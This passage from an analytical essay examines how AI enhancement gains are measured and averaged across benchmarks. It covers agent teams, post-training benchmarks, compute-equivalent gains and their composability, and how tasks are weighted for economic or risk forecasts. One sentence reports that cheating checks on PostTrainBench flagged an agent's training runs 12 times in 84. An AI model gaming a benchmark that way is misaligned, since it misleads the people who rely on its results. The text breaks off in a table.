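In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of scaffolds that divide a task among several agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the prompts, tools and overall computing budget the same.

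In one kind of team, a central agent hands out the work and checks what comes back. This structure raised the average success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. On PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, a relative loss of 50%. It made almost no difference on web browsing (up 0.2%) or workplace tasks (down 1.2%). Averaging these four relative changes gives a gain of 7%, but averaging the same results in percentage points gives a loss of 0.3 points, so whether the sign of the overall effect is positive or negative depends on the averaging method.

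The loss on PlanCraft fairly clearly comes from dividing work unnecessarily. To craft an item, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts it. A team might assign the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. The agents then spend much of their budget on messages to each other. Financial analysis divides more naturally into parts that agents can work on separately.

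All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent at fixing software, by 2% to 15%. On command-line tasks, the results ranged from a 19% loss to a 2% gain. These two benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the results from measurable features of the tasks and teams. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but explained only 37% of the variation in performance. It seems easier to predict which scaffold will suit a task than how much it will help.

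### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, and the benefit again depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that models without this training come close to the best fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fall well short of them on difficult maths problems and on following instructions.

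An average can rise even when some of the tasks in it get worse. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) fine-tuned six models on ten categories of data, one at a time, and tested the 60 resulting models on five question-answering benchmarks. The mean score rose in all 60 cases, but all five scores rose in only 35. Without the two science benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA, the mean rose in 45 cases, and the average gain for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.55 points to 0.004. Four of the six models still improved on the remaining three-task mean with every category of data, so the benefit was fairly broad, though less universal than it appeared from the five-task mean.

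Gains can be just as uneven within one subject. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 training runs from two small base models on up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Runs from the same base model largely agreed on which of the hardest problems improved, but the correlation between the two base models was only 0.25. Signals available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem, explained 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other. The gains of another model that had already been trained were a better predictor. This suggests that a forecaster should measure gains on the model in question, or at least a similar one, rather than rely on a general ranking of problems by difficulty.

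After post-training, a model can fail every time at tasks it sometimes solved before. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) tested 42 model-benchmark pairs, with 128 attempts at each task before post-training and 128 after. In every pair, the base model solved some tasks at least once that the post-trained model never solved. Post-training also made success much more reliable on many other tasks, which matters more to a user who wants a correct answer the first time. It enabled models to solve many new tasks mainly when the models were small and the benchmarks tested calling software functions or shopping online.

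### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can post-train models. Each agent had one H100 chip and ten hours to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark. It could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Each agent had 28 separate assignments, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks.

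The table shows scores averaged over the four base models, including scores for the versions trained by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original tests. The official versions are the developers' own post-trained models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
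| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

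Scores rose by 74 points on function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to a piece of software, and by 3 points on competition maths. The 17-point gain on GPQA is less impressive than it looks, because the base models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. They scored that low mainly because they often failed to answer in the required format.

Opus 4.6 beat a base model with examples in its prompt by 5.1 points overall, but this lead came entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks, Opus 4.6's simple average was 20.5 and the base model's was 21.8. This is a reason to doubt that the final score measures broad competence at post-training, as Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says it does.

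Rank and colleagues give more weight to benchmarks on which the official versions improved less. Function calling therefore has a weight of only about 7.5% in the score, but it accounts for more than a third of Opus 4.6's gain over the base models. With equal weights, it would account for more than half.

On some narrow tasks, agents trained models to higher scores than the developers had. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for the official version. However, the agent only had to improve this one test score, while Google was building a general assistant.

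The scores are also noisy. Opus 4.6's function-calling result had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across three runs. Checks for cheating flagged its work 12 times in 84 runs, including 8 times on HumanEval. A flagged run receives the base model's score, so these penalties may explain part of Opus 4.6's weak programming result.

*PostTrainBench* covers only text. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) set a similar challenge for models that also handle images, audio and video, using eight tasks and six agents. In 52% of the 48 combinations of task and agent, the trained model did worse than the base model, and the best agent's average gain was only 0.73 points. One agent, Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash, gained 2.80 points on a benchmark of questions about images and lost 2.26 on one about video.

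On the original benchmark, newer agents make broader gains. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The version that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official version on function calling, 93.5 to 84.0, and came within 3 points of it on graduate-level science and health advice. It remained far behind on creative writing, 13.6 to 49.2. These figures cover only one base model, so they are not directly comparable with the averages in the table.

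Better scaffolds also help. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) changed only the scaffold and raised the seven-benchmark average from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2, and from 35.7 to 42.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of about 7 points for each of two quite different models.

Models with similar average scores can perform very differently on individual tasks. In *TrainExplorer*, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 have almost the same overall score, 30.8 and 30.3. The model that Opus 4.8 trained scored 47 on function calling and 29 on programming, while the one that Kimi K3 trained scored 0 and 59.

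## How separate gains are averaged into one trend

In their draft, Lifland and colleagues list 19 enhancements published between May 2020 and October 2023, and sort them into the same five groups as the survey by Davidson and colleagues. To get a single rate of improvement, Lifland and colleagues estimate each enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on the average task, combine the gains of all the enhancements available at each date, and fit a line to the totals.

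### The one-fifth rule

The adjustment to the average task started from the five benchmark categories that seemed most relevant to forecasting risk: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections of many tests. An enhancement that helped with only one category would be credited with one fifth of its gain, and one that helped with two would get two fifths. Lifland and colleagues called this rule very naive. WebGPT seemed to help a little outside question answering, so its gain of 20 became 20 × 2/5 = 8.

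Multiplying 20 by 2/5 gives 8, the same as averaging 20, 20, 0, 0 and 0. But an enhancement that makes no difference has a CEG of 1. A CEG of 0 would mean that a plain model could match the enhanced one with no training. Averaging 20, 20, 1, 1 and 1 gives 8.6, so the error hardly matters for WebGPT.

Whether "no gain" counts as 0 or 1 matters more for weaker methods. CodeT, a scaffold that has a model write test cases for its own code and use them to choose a solution, had a CEG of about 4 on HumanEval. The one-fifth rule would give it 0.8 on the average task, which would mean it made the model worse. Counting "no gain" as 1 gives 1.6. Lifland and colleagues entered 2, so they evidently didn't apply the rule mechanically. But they did count "no gain" as 0 in their entry for RETRO, whose gain they describe as varying "from 0 to 43".

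The type of average makes a much bigger difference. The geometric mean of 20, 20, 1, 1 and 1 is only 3.3. This is the fifth root of their product, which can also be found by averaging their logarithms and converting back.

A footnote in the draft describes the table's averages as "a hacky sort of logarithmic average" that leans towards the lower values. This is closer to a geometric mean than to the arithmetic mean used for WebGPT's 8, and how far it leans varies from row to row. The LATS scaffold had gains of 20 and 400 on two benchmarks. The table lists 20, though the geometric mean is 89 and the arithmetic mean is 210. For few-shot prompting, the table lists the full 26 from SuperGLUE. According to the footnote, the table should at least use one approach consistently.

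### Three averages of the same gains

Suppose an enhancement has CEGs of 1, 1, 1.5, 5 and 400 on five tasks. The arithmetic mean is 81.7, the geometric mean is 5.0 and the median is 1.5. All three are correct, but they measure different things.

The arithmetic mean gives the increase in total compute for a developer who trains five specialist models, one for each task, with the same amount of compute each. To match the enhancement through extra training alone, that developer would need 81.7 times as much compute in total, and 98% of it would go to a single task. This measure fits a general model poorly, because a developer trains a general model once for all tasks. A single model without the enhancement would need 400 times the compute to match the enhanced model on all five tasks.

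The geometric mean averages the gains in orders of magnitude. It has a useful meaning if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same rate on every benchmark. In that case, a plain model with five times the compute would have the same average score as the enhanced model. The plain model would do better on three of the tasks, equally well on one, and much worse on the task with the gain of 400.

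Benchmarks rarely respond to compute that evenly. An enhancement might add 9 points on each of two benchmarks, where ten times the compute adds 15 points on one and 2 on the other. The CEGs are then about 4 and 32,000, and their geometric mean is about 355. But the enhancement adds 18 points in total and ten times the compute adds 17, so a model without the enhancement could reach the same average score with about 11 times the compute. The geometric mean reduces the influence of a huge CEG, but it can still be far too high when one benchmark barely responds to scaling. A forecaster who cares about the average score should average the scores first, then convert the result into compute.

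The median describes a typical task. Half of the tasks gain at least 1.5, and the median stays the same whether the largest gain is 6 or 6 million. However, it can produce ties between systems when there are only about ten tasks. This is partly why *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) left it out when recalculating the overall scores on language-model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means.

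The three averages also differ in how much they suffer from a bad estimate. The 400 for LATS, for example, could plausibly be 150 or 1,800. Here is the effect of putting each value into the example:

| Largest CEG | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 31.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 81.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,800 | 361.7 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

Real gains can be as uneven as the invented ones. Besides the gain of 26 on SuperGLUE, Lifland and colleagues note eight other results for few-shot prompting. Six were between 1 and 2, and two were over 200. If we count the six as 1.5 each and the two as 200 each, the arithmetic mean is 51, the geometric mean is 5.1 and the median is 1.5.

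### The same dispute about computer speeds

Computer engineers have argued about this since at least the 1980s, because they also test machines on a set of programs and want one figure for speed. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that anyone averaging results expressed as ratios to a baseline should use the geometric mean. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, illustrates the reason with two machines:

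| | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds |

With A as the baseline, B takes 10 times as long on the first program and 0.1 times as long on the second. The arithmetic mean is 5.05, so B appears to take about five times as long as A. With B as the baseline, the same calculation makes A appear to take about five times as long as B. The geometric mean is 1 whichever baseline is used.

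But B finishes both programs in about a ninth of the time. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, used the same times and concluded that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". The two machines would be equally fast overall only if someone ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. Smith recommended adding up the times, weighted by how much each program matters, before comparing machines. When results are speeds instead of times, the harmonic mean (the number of results divided by the sum of their reciprocals) gives the same ranking as total time.

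Smith also showed that the dispute had become more pressing because the vector computers of the time made large differences in speed between programs more likely. The three means nearly agree when a machine runs two programs at similar speeds, but they differ by orders of magnitude when it runs one a thousand times faster than the other. CEGs often vary by a factor of a thousand or more.

*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) argues that no mean can properly summarise the speedups of different programs, and that the geometric mean should be used for successive speedups of the same program. The choice of mean was still disputed in 2024, when a paper by Lieven Eeckhout called for replacing the geometric mean with the harmonic mean.

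Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, tries to settle which mean to use by asking which changes should count equally. If doubling the speed of any program is equally valuable, the geometric mean is right. If saving a second on any program is equally valuable, the average has to be based on total time. The choice determines how much one large improvement counts. If one of two equally fast programs becomes ten times faster, that counts the same as making both 5.5 times faster under the arithmetic mean, a little over 3 times under the geometric mean, and 1.8 times under the harmonic mean.

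I find no reason to think AI benchmarks escape the problem.

On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much AI agents can speed up existing programs, Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13 times. GPT-6 Astra reaches a set speedup target most often and comes first on the benchmark's main score, which ranks agents in the same order as a harmonic mean.

Smith's argument depends on total time being a real quantity that users care about. CEGs have no obvious equivalent total, since nobody trains a separate model for each task and adds up the training costs. This makes the geometric mean a better default than the arithmetic mean for CEGs, provided compute improves the benchmarks at similar rates.

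### Averaging before combining

Lifland and colleagues averaged each enhancement's gain across tasks and then combined the averages. With an arithmetic mean, averaging before combining can produce an error even if the enhancements work together perfectly.

Suppose a browser has a CEG of 20 on question answering and 1 on coding, and a code-testing scaffold has those values reversed. Each has an arithmetic mean of 10.5, and multiplying the two means gives about 110. But a model with both enhancements has a CEG of 20 on each task, so the true average is 20. If both enhancements helped only with question answering, the combined CEGs would be 400 and 1, with an average of about 200, so 110 would be too low.

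The geometric mean avoids this error. Each enhancement has a geometric mean gain of about 4.5. In both cases the product of these means is 20, which equals the geometric mean of the combined gains. That fits the 2009 paper's view that the geometric mean suits successive improvements.

### The composability formula

Enhancements usually overlap, so multiplying their full gains would count some of the benefit twice. Lifland and colleagues accounted for this with composability, which is how much of an enhancement's separate gain remains when it is combined with others. Within each group, they raised the smaller of two gains to a power between 0, which removes the gain, and 1, which keeps all of it, before multiplying.

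The estimate for tools starts with WebGPT's gain of 8. RETRO's gain of 2 is raised to a composability exponent of only 0.2 because RETRO also looks up text, so the combined gain is 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer's gain of 7 gets an exponent of 0.3 because it adds some new tools, which brings the total to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. By October 2023, the group totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

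To combine the groups, they sorted the totals from highest to lowest, called them C₀ to C₄, and calculated

Total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

where M is a single composability constant. They chose M = 0.6, so the largest total counts in full and the others get exponents of 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and about 0.13. The total can therefore never fall below the largest group's, and each further group adds less.

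The exponents depend only on rank, so a new method's effect on the total can depend heavily on how it is grouped. Reasoning training, with a CEG of about 10 by Epoch AI's estimate, came after the period the draft's list covers. Its gain would rank last and raise the total by only about 20% if entered as a sixth group, but would raise the total tenfold if entered under fine-tuning data with full composability. Nothing in the formula determines whether a new method overlaps with the old ones, so the person drawing up the groups has to decide.

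### How well enhancements combine

Lifland and colleagues settled on 0.6 by weighing general considerations, checking a few combinations and drawing on their estimates within the groups. Their clearest test used HotpotQA, where ReAct alone had a CEG of 4 and LATS alone had about 400, so a combination with no overlap should have 1,600. The published score for the two together implied about 1,850, a composability slightly above 1. This surprised them because they had thought LATS made ReAct more or less redundant. This is one result on one benchmark, and it depends on the uncertain estimate of 400.

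Cost is a good reason to expect smaller gains in practice. By the draft's definition, an enhancement can make a model at most 100 times as expensive to run, but its table lists about 160 times for LATS and 200 times for a verifier. Using the verifier to choose among 200 complete LATS runs could cost 32,000 times as much as a single answer. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their composability estimates significantly overstate the gain for anyone with limited compute.

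Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since measured combinations more directly in *Beyond the Model*. They added five kinds of component to a simple scaffold, first separately and then all together, and tested each version on ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a whole software project from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, the two best components added 5.91 and 4.57 points separately, and the full set added 7.37. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two best added 4.46 and 3.54, and the full set added 6.21.

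On a log-linear benchmark, raising a CEG to the power 0.6 means keeping 60% of the points gained. The draft's constant would therefore predict gains of 8.7 points for Qwen and 6.6 for DeepSeek from the two best components alone. The measured gains correspond to a composability of about 0.3 for Qwen and 0.5 for DeepSeek. These values are rough because the full set also included a method for compressing the agent's history, which lowered the two models' scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points when used alone.

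Other results are harder to convert into a constant. *Harness^2* (2026) improved a scaffold's average score from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the stored skills lowered the average by 5.3 points, and removing the prompt-related parts lowered it by 1.5. These drops measure what each part adds to a nearly complete scaffold, while most of the draft's figures measure what a method adds to a plain model. *Asclepius* (2026) describes an agent for clinical work that revises an operating manual from experience. The manual raised the overall score by 0.18 alone and by 0.12 when added to two other components. Those gains would give a composability of about two thirds, but the 0.12 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

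### The trend and its sensitivity

With M = 0.6, the fitted line rises by 1 order of magnitude a year, so enhancements would multiply a fixed model's effective training compute by ten every year. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take this number too seriously and gave slopes for other values of M that they considered defensible. The slopes in the table below are theirs. The totals apply their formula to the final group totals, and the last column extends each slope for three years.

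| M | Total CEG, October 2023 | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 63 times |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 250 times |
| 0.6 | 46,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 63,000 times |

A risk assessor who extends the trend for three years could therefore conclude that a leaked model will gain as much as it would from either 63 or 63,000 times the training compute, depending only on the value of M. The gains in the table are the same in both cases.

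The data also contain a gap. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 at a method to which the draft assigns a composability of zero, so the method should have added nothing. A row may be missing. Minerva, which the draft mentions elsewhere, is not in the table, and an entry with a gain of 20 and a composability of 0.5 would produce exactly 134. Recalculating the totals at M = 0.6 shows how much depends on it:

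| Date | Total CEG with the jump | Total CEG without it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 26 | 26 |
| End of 2021 | 350 | 350 |
| End of 2022 | 9,300 | 2,500 |
| October 2023 | 46,000 | 19,000 |

Without the jump, average growth between the first and last dates falls from 0.95 to 0.84 orders of magnitude a year, a modest change compared with the effect of M. Removing the jump also makes growth about equal in 2022 and 2023, whereas it was much faster in 2022 when the jump was included.

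Part of the rise comes from when each group of methods enters the table. The table has no fine-tuning method before March 2022 and no scaffold before July 2022, so the total increases as these groups are added. The gains also come from papers that used different base models, although the trend is meant to describe a single fixed model. Hu and colleagues show that the benefit of a scaffold can depend greatly on the base model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the scaffold OpenHands beat a simpler one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently benefited from a more complex scaffold.

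Lifland and colleagues considered several such biases. Rising spending on enhancements would make the trend too steep, and enhancements that they missed or could not quantify would make it too shallow. They expected the biases to roughly cancel out, but gave no supporting calculation.

### Two separate errors

Averaging over tasks and combining enhancements can go wrong independently. If the averaging made every group total three times too high, the overall total would be about 13 times too high at M = 0.6 and about 40 times too high at M = 0.8, because the error is multiplied in once for each group, with a smaller exponent each time. The error would also make the trend steeper, because it is applied once in 2020, when the table has one group, and five times by 2023.

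An error in a single entry may have little effect on the overall total. Replacing WebGPT's 8 with the geometric mean of 3.3 lowers the total for tools from 16 to about 10, but tools are the smallest group, so the overall total falls by only about 5%. The same proportional error in the largest group would lower the overall total by about a quarter.

The draft sometimes mixes the two problems. One of its reasons for a low M is that published gains tend to come from tasks that suit each method. That is a reason to lower a method's average gain, which Lifland and colleagues had already tried to do by adjusting each figure to the average task. Lowering M as well risks correcting for the same bias twice.

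Composability is the easier of the two to measure. Testing every combination of five methods, one from each group, would require only 32 configurations per benchmark, all with the same base model. The results would replace M with interactions measured separately for each benchmark.

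## Which tasks should count, and for what purpose

Measuring every gain separately still leaves open how much each task should count. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, write the average task in its simplest mathematical form. If f(t) is a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, they define the model's generality as

E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

This is the expected score on a task drawn at random from the task distribution Q. Dhar and colleagues ask only for "a diverse and representative sample of tasks". That leaves Q unspecified, because a sample can represent any distribution and the formula works with any Q.

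A plain average changes with the choice of tasks. One proposal is to arrange tasks by difficulty and measure how quickly success falls as they get harder. This adds useful information, because two models with the same average can behave very differently if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. But it requires a single scale of difficulty for all kinds of work, and someone still has to decide which tasks to include.

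There are at least three reasonable ways to weight tasks. An economist might weight them by the wages paid for them or the hours people spend on them. A company that sells AI might weight them by how often customers give them to its models. A risk assessor might weight them by how much they contribute to a specific harm, such as breaking into a company's computers.

Suppose a new scaffold lets a model run and test its own code. In the table below, all the numbers are invented.

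| Task type | Gain in points | Share of wages | Share of requests to AI | Part in a computer break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 1 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Looking things up | 5 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Programming | 20 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Supervising people | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Average gain | | 3.2 | 6.4 | 17 |

The scaffold is the same in every column, but its average gain is more than five times as large for the risk assessor as for the economist. Lifland and colleagues wanted a number for forecasting risk, so they needed the last column, which is also the hardest to fill in. Governments publish wages and AI companies can count requests, but there are no records of an attack that hasn't happened, so the assessor has to work out the weights from an account of how the attack would proceed.

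### Samples of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful attempts to sample tasks by economic value. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector it selects the occupations with the highest total wages, excluding any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. This leaves 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

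Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose occupations, but not to weight them. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so a simple average over tasks gives them all equal weight, even if total wages in one are ten times those in another. Anyone who wants a wage-weighted average has to calculate it from the results for each occupation.

The benchmark covers only part of what these professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that involve talking to other people, using proprietary software, handling personal data or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also put all the necessary context into the prompt. When they removed some of it, the models did worse.

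Experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models passed the human baseline while the economic effects of AI remained muted. That is some evidence that the tasks do not represent whole jobs, but it isn't conclusive, because businesses can take years or decades to adopt a new technology.

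GDPval can also measure gains that would show up little or not at all on a benchmark that only accepts typed answers. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully, including by converting them to images and looking at the layout. Before this, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The new prompt eliminated the squares and raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points.

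Another approach is to collect work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each one includes the client's instructions, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

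Upwork divides its work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues judged 43 of them suitable for the benchmark, and the final projects cover 23. They excluded physical work, tutoring and other jobs that require contact with the client, and team roles such as project management. They also excluded search engine optimisation, because it takes time to see whether it worked, and back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily check it in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues consider the benchmark highly representative of remote work. Brand and Burnham are more doubtful, and note that it favours multimedia projects such as animation and product design because evaluators need to inspect the output visually.

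In February 2026, the best AI score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, it was 30%. Some of the difference comes from the scoring and the scaffolds, but the tasks also differ a great deal. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and they usually produce a document or spreadsheet. A Remote Labor Index task might involve building and animating a 3D model of a pair of earbuds. The average of 74% and 4% is 39%, which would be a poor guide to either kind of work.

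Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported a best score of 16.1% in July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best score at 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third at 6.3%.

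Some of this increase comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a time limit of one hour and little of the relevant software. The newer ones have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work and asks for revisions. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines new models with new enhancements, the two trends that Lifland and colleagues wanted to separate.

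Even within one sample, it matters whether each project counts equally or in proportion to its price. These are the original results for four of the agents, with the last column calculated from the total value of all the projects, $143,991:

| Agent | Share of projects completed | Value of completed projects | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
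| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Grok 4 scores higher than GPT-5 by number of projects completed but lower by value. This is weak evidence about the two models, because Grok 4 completed only five projects and GPT-5 four. But all four agents score much lower by value than by number, since they mostly completed cheaper projects. The score by number is more useful for forecasting how many freelancers will lose a commission, and the score by value for forecasting how much income they will lose.

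### What people already give to AI

Forecasters can weight tasks by how often they appear in usage records, without having to invent any tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve. These weights are the natural choice for estimating how much an improvement will help existing users next month.

An average weighted by past usage is much less suitable for forecasting new uses. People tend to stop asking for things that a model does badly, so usage records give those tasks little weight. Suppose hardly anyone asks AI to edit videos because the results are poor. An improvement that made the results excellent would barely affect an average weighted by last year's requests, although it might change what people ask for within weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage and adoption measures lagging indicators for a similar reason,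 and they designed GDPval partly to cover work where few people use AI yet.

Counting requests also ignores how much work each one involves. A question about how to spell a word counts as much as a request for a complete program, unless somebody weights requests by the time saved or the value of the result.

### Tasks that are cheap to score

The tasks in a benchmark also have to be practical to test. On the public part of GDPval, each model produced three answers to each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model takes about as many hours as a person works in a year. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index are faster, at 11.4 minutes per judgement, but three judgements on each of 240 projects still take about 137 hours.

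Automatic scoring costs almost nothing to repeat, so researchers have a strong reason to choose tasks with a clear right answer, even when they are interested in other work. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained and automatically scorable. METR acknowledges that most jobs are messier. It found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. A benchmark of easily scored tasks will also tend to overstate the gain from reasoning training, which helps most on such tasks.

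An obvious solution is to have a language model do the grading. The Center for AI Safety tried this by building an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and compares them. The researchers adjusted the judge so that its average score for four earlier agents matched the human figure of 3.3%. They then tested it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
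| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in roughly the right order but made them look two to three times as capable as they were. One of GPT-5.5's projects, designing a bathroom in 3D and submitting a realistic picture of it, suggests why. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D design was crude and malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still bad at using professional software. The judge therefore made its largest mistakes on the newest models, which matter most to forecasters.

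Selection can also make a benchmark too hard. Brand and Burnham report that APEX-Agents' developers used language models to make its tasks harder. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing strong models, but a score of 30% on tasks chosen for difficulty doesn't mean AI can do 30% of a lawyer's work.

### How the mix of work changes

Suppose clients post 100 jobs, half of them translations and half negotiations. A model can do 90% of the translations and 10% of the negotiations, so its average is 50%. Clients then start giving 40 of the translations directly to the model and stop posting them. The model can do 9 of the 10 translations still posted and 5 of the 50 negotiations, so its average on posted jobs falls to 23%, even though the model hasn't changed. Its average on the jobs that clients now give to it directly is 90%.

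Something like this may be happening to freelance work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, cites the data company Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

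These figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused, since a weak market could also reduce postings. The difference between entry-level projects and the rest is more informative because it means the mix of work has changed. Upwork also told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, so at least half of that benchmark's projects are in the price range where demand is falling.

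Other kinds of work are growing. Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings therefore rose by about 65%, so this category's weight grows faster when measured by contracts than by earnings. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, also finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and longer hours.

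A fixed set of tasks is still the best way to compare models over time, because a changing set would mix progress in AI with changes in the work. But as work changes, the results gradually come to describe how well AI can do the work of the past. The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures how much of the freelance work of roughly the early 2020s an AI agent could do today. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an agent able to do all of it, without having been trained for those projects, would probably have general skills that carry over to new jobs. That is plausible for an agent that scores 100%, but less convincing for one that scores 15.8%, which may simply be good at the kinds of project that are disappearing.

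### How tasks combine

Weights are not enough to turn scores into a forecast, because the outcome also determines how the tasks combine. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on three tasks and 10% of the time on a fourth. The power mean covers most of the usual ways to average these rates:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the success rates, n is the number of tasks, and the forecaster chooses p. Lower values of p give more influence to the tasks with the lowest success rates. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. If some tasks matter more than others, the forecaster can replace the division by n with weights that add up to 1.

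| p | Type of average | Result for 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 0.90 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.70 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.52 |
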